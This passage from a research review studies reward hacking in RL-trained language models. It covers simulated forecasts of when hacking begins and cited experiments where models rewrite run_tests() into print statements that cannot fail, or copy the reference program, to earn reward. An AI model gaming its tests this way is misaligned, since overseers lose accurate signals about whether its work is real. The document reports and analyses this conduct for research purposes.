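Nearly a thousand prompts could affect one another in almost a million ways. To keep the number of parameters manageable, SimHack gives each prompt two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences other prompts and one for how they influence it. It then draws a simulated batch, updates the log-odds and repeats. Running this simulation 100 times for one training recipe gives a range of possible onsets.

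Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted eight new recipes for the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, about half the error from using five real runs of the same recipe. This average slightly understates the error because both methods had zero error on the recipe with a lower learning rate. Those runs probably never reached onset and so received the last step as their value. Without that recipe, the error was 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

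The simulator also ranked eight prompt orders fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between its predictions and the real onsets of hacking. The four orders chosen with its help delayed hacking and raised honest accuracy before onset by 4.7% in relative terms.

#### Could it simulate imitation?

Deng and colleagues note that other reinforcement learning algorithms could use the same framework with a different training signal. Extending it to filtered imitation is only a proposal, and it would need at least three changes:

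1. The simulator would draw all the samples for a round before making any updates.
2. Only samples that the filter kept would influence the model. Failed attempts at tampering would need their own category, because imitation ignores them.
3. The push towards a behavior would shrink as its probability approached its frequency in the kept data. Otherwise the simulated model would keep moving after it had matched the dataset.

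Fitting this version would take new training runs in which researchers sample from the model at several points during fine-tuning, because one round gives only one before-and-after comparison for each prompt. Using the same prompts and starting model as in the GRPO runs would let them compare how strongly each method spreads a hack between prompts. Similar estimates would suggest that any difference in onset comes mainly from how often each method draws new samples. Researchers would still need real runs of both methods to check the predictions.

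### Hacking that retreats and returns

A high starting hack rate says little if the hacks don't work. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the ability to rewrite run_tests() and trained them with GRPO on LeetCode problems. Each update used 256 outputs. They ran each model with five random seeds and saw the same sequence every time:

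| Training steps | Main behavior |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Many outputs rewrite the tests, but with checks that the model's own program fails |
| 10–25 | The model turns to honest solutions and rarely finds one |
| After 25 | The model rewrites the tests again, now replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail |

By the end, Phi hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. When Wu and Tang removed the ability to rewrite tests, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for models trained without the loophole.

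This may also help explain why the starting hack rate predicted the onset of hacking poorly in Deng and colleagues' runs. Their count for the overwritten tests includes failed attempts, which earn less reward and become rarer during training. The frequency of working exploits might be a better predictor.

Wu and Tang then tested whether a shortage of honest successes causes hacking to return. On easier problems, Phi kept solving honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, still did. They next limited how many correct outputs could contribute to each update, again on the easier problems. Lowering the limit in steps from 50 to 10 brought hacking back sooner in both models. This is fairly direct evidence that honest passes hold exploits back by competing with them for influence on the update. Capping samples per prompt in imitation could weaken the same competition.

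*Kevin* (2025), a study of models trained to write fast code for graphics processors, describes the same problem. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. When it couldn't write a correct program of its own, these copies were probably the only outputs that earned a reward, and normalizing the advantages then magnified their effect. A 32-billion-parameter model did better, but it sometimes optimized only the trivial operations.

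An honest phase can also occur when the exploit works from the start. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and the exploit always succeeds. If the exploit starts out rare, the model first learns to solve tasks honestly and shifts to the exploit only after much more training. With small batches, the model finds the exploit early in some runs, even from starting points that look safe under exact gradients. A short online run that stays honest is therefore weak evidence that a longer run would stay honest too.

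Wu and Tang did not test filtered imitation. It would also make the failed rewrites rarer, because they would never enter its dataset. If the sampled outputs included enough working examples of the print-statement version, that version could spread in the first round without an honest phase in between.

### One round against one update

A round of imitation and an online update are very different amounts of training, and neither has a standard size:

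| Experiment | Unit | Samples drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory coding problems, 2023 | One imitation round | 149,888 |
| Multiple-choice tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo | One imitation round | 2,000 |
| LeetCode, usual GRPO settings | One online update | 256 |
| Digit-replacement task with a copied hint | One online update | 16 |

The coding round used as many samples as 585 LeetCode updates. One such round can spread an exploit much further than one online update because it can fit the accepted samples over many gradient steps. But an online run with the same number of samples changes its sampling distribution hundreds of times. Transfer, ease of learning and early leads can all compound from one change to the next, which can't happen within a single imitation round.

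The evidence that this makes exploits grow faster online depends on how growth is measured. Chaudhry's comparison is the best support for faster growth per sample and per update, though it measured correct answers, not exploits. Wu and Tang's runs show that a working exploit can begin to take over after about 6,400 online samples, but they don't show how many samples imitation would need.

The leaked-answer experiment on BigMath did count exploits and also suggests faster growth per update, but its number of imitation updates is an estimate.

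No experiment has compared the two methods at equal reward. The closest substitute is the digit task of Moya and colleagues. If the earlier derivation holds, GRPO ended that task with a much higher hacked share than perfect imitation would have. But they had taught the model the exploit beforehand. For ordinary bugs like those in Zhang's experiment, online training may have no disadvantage.
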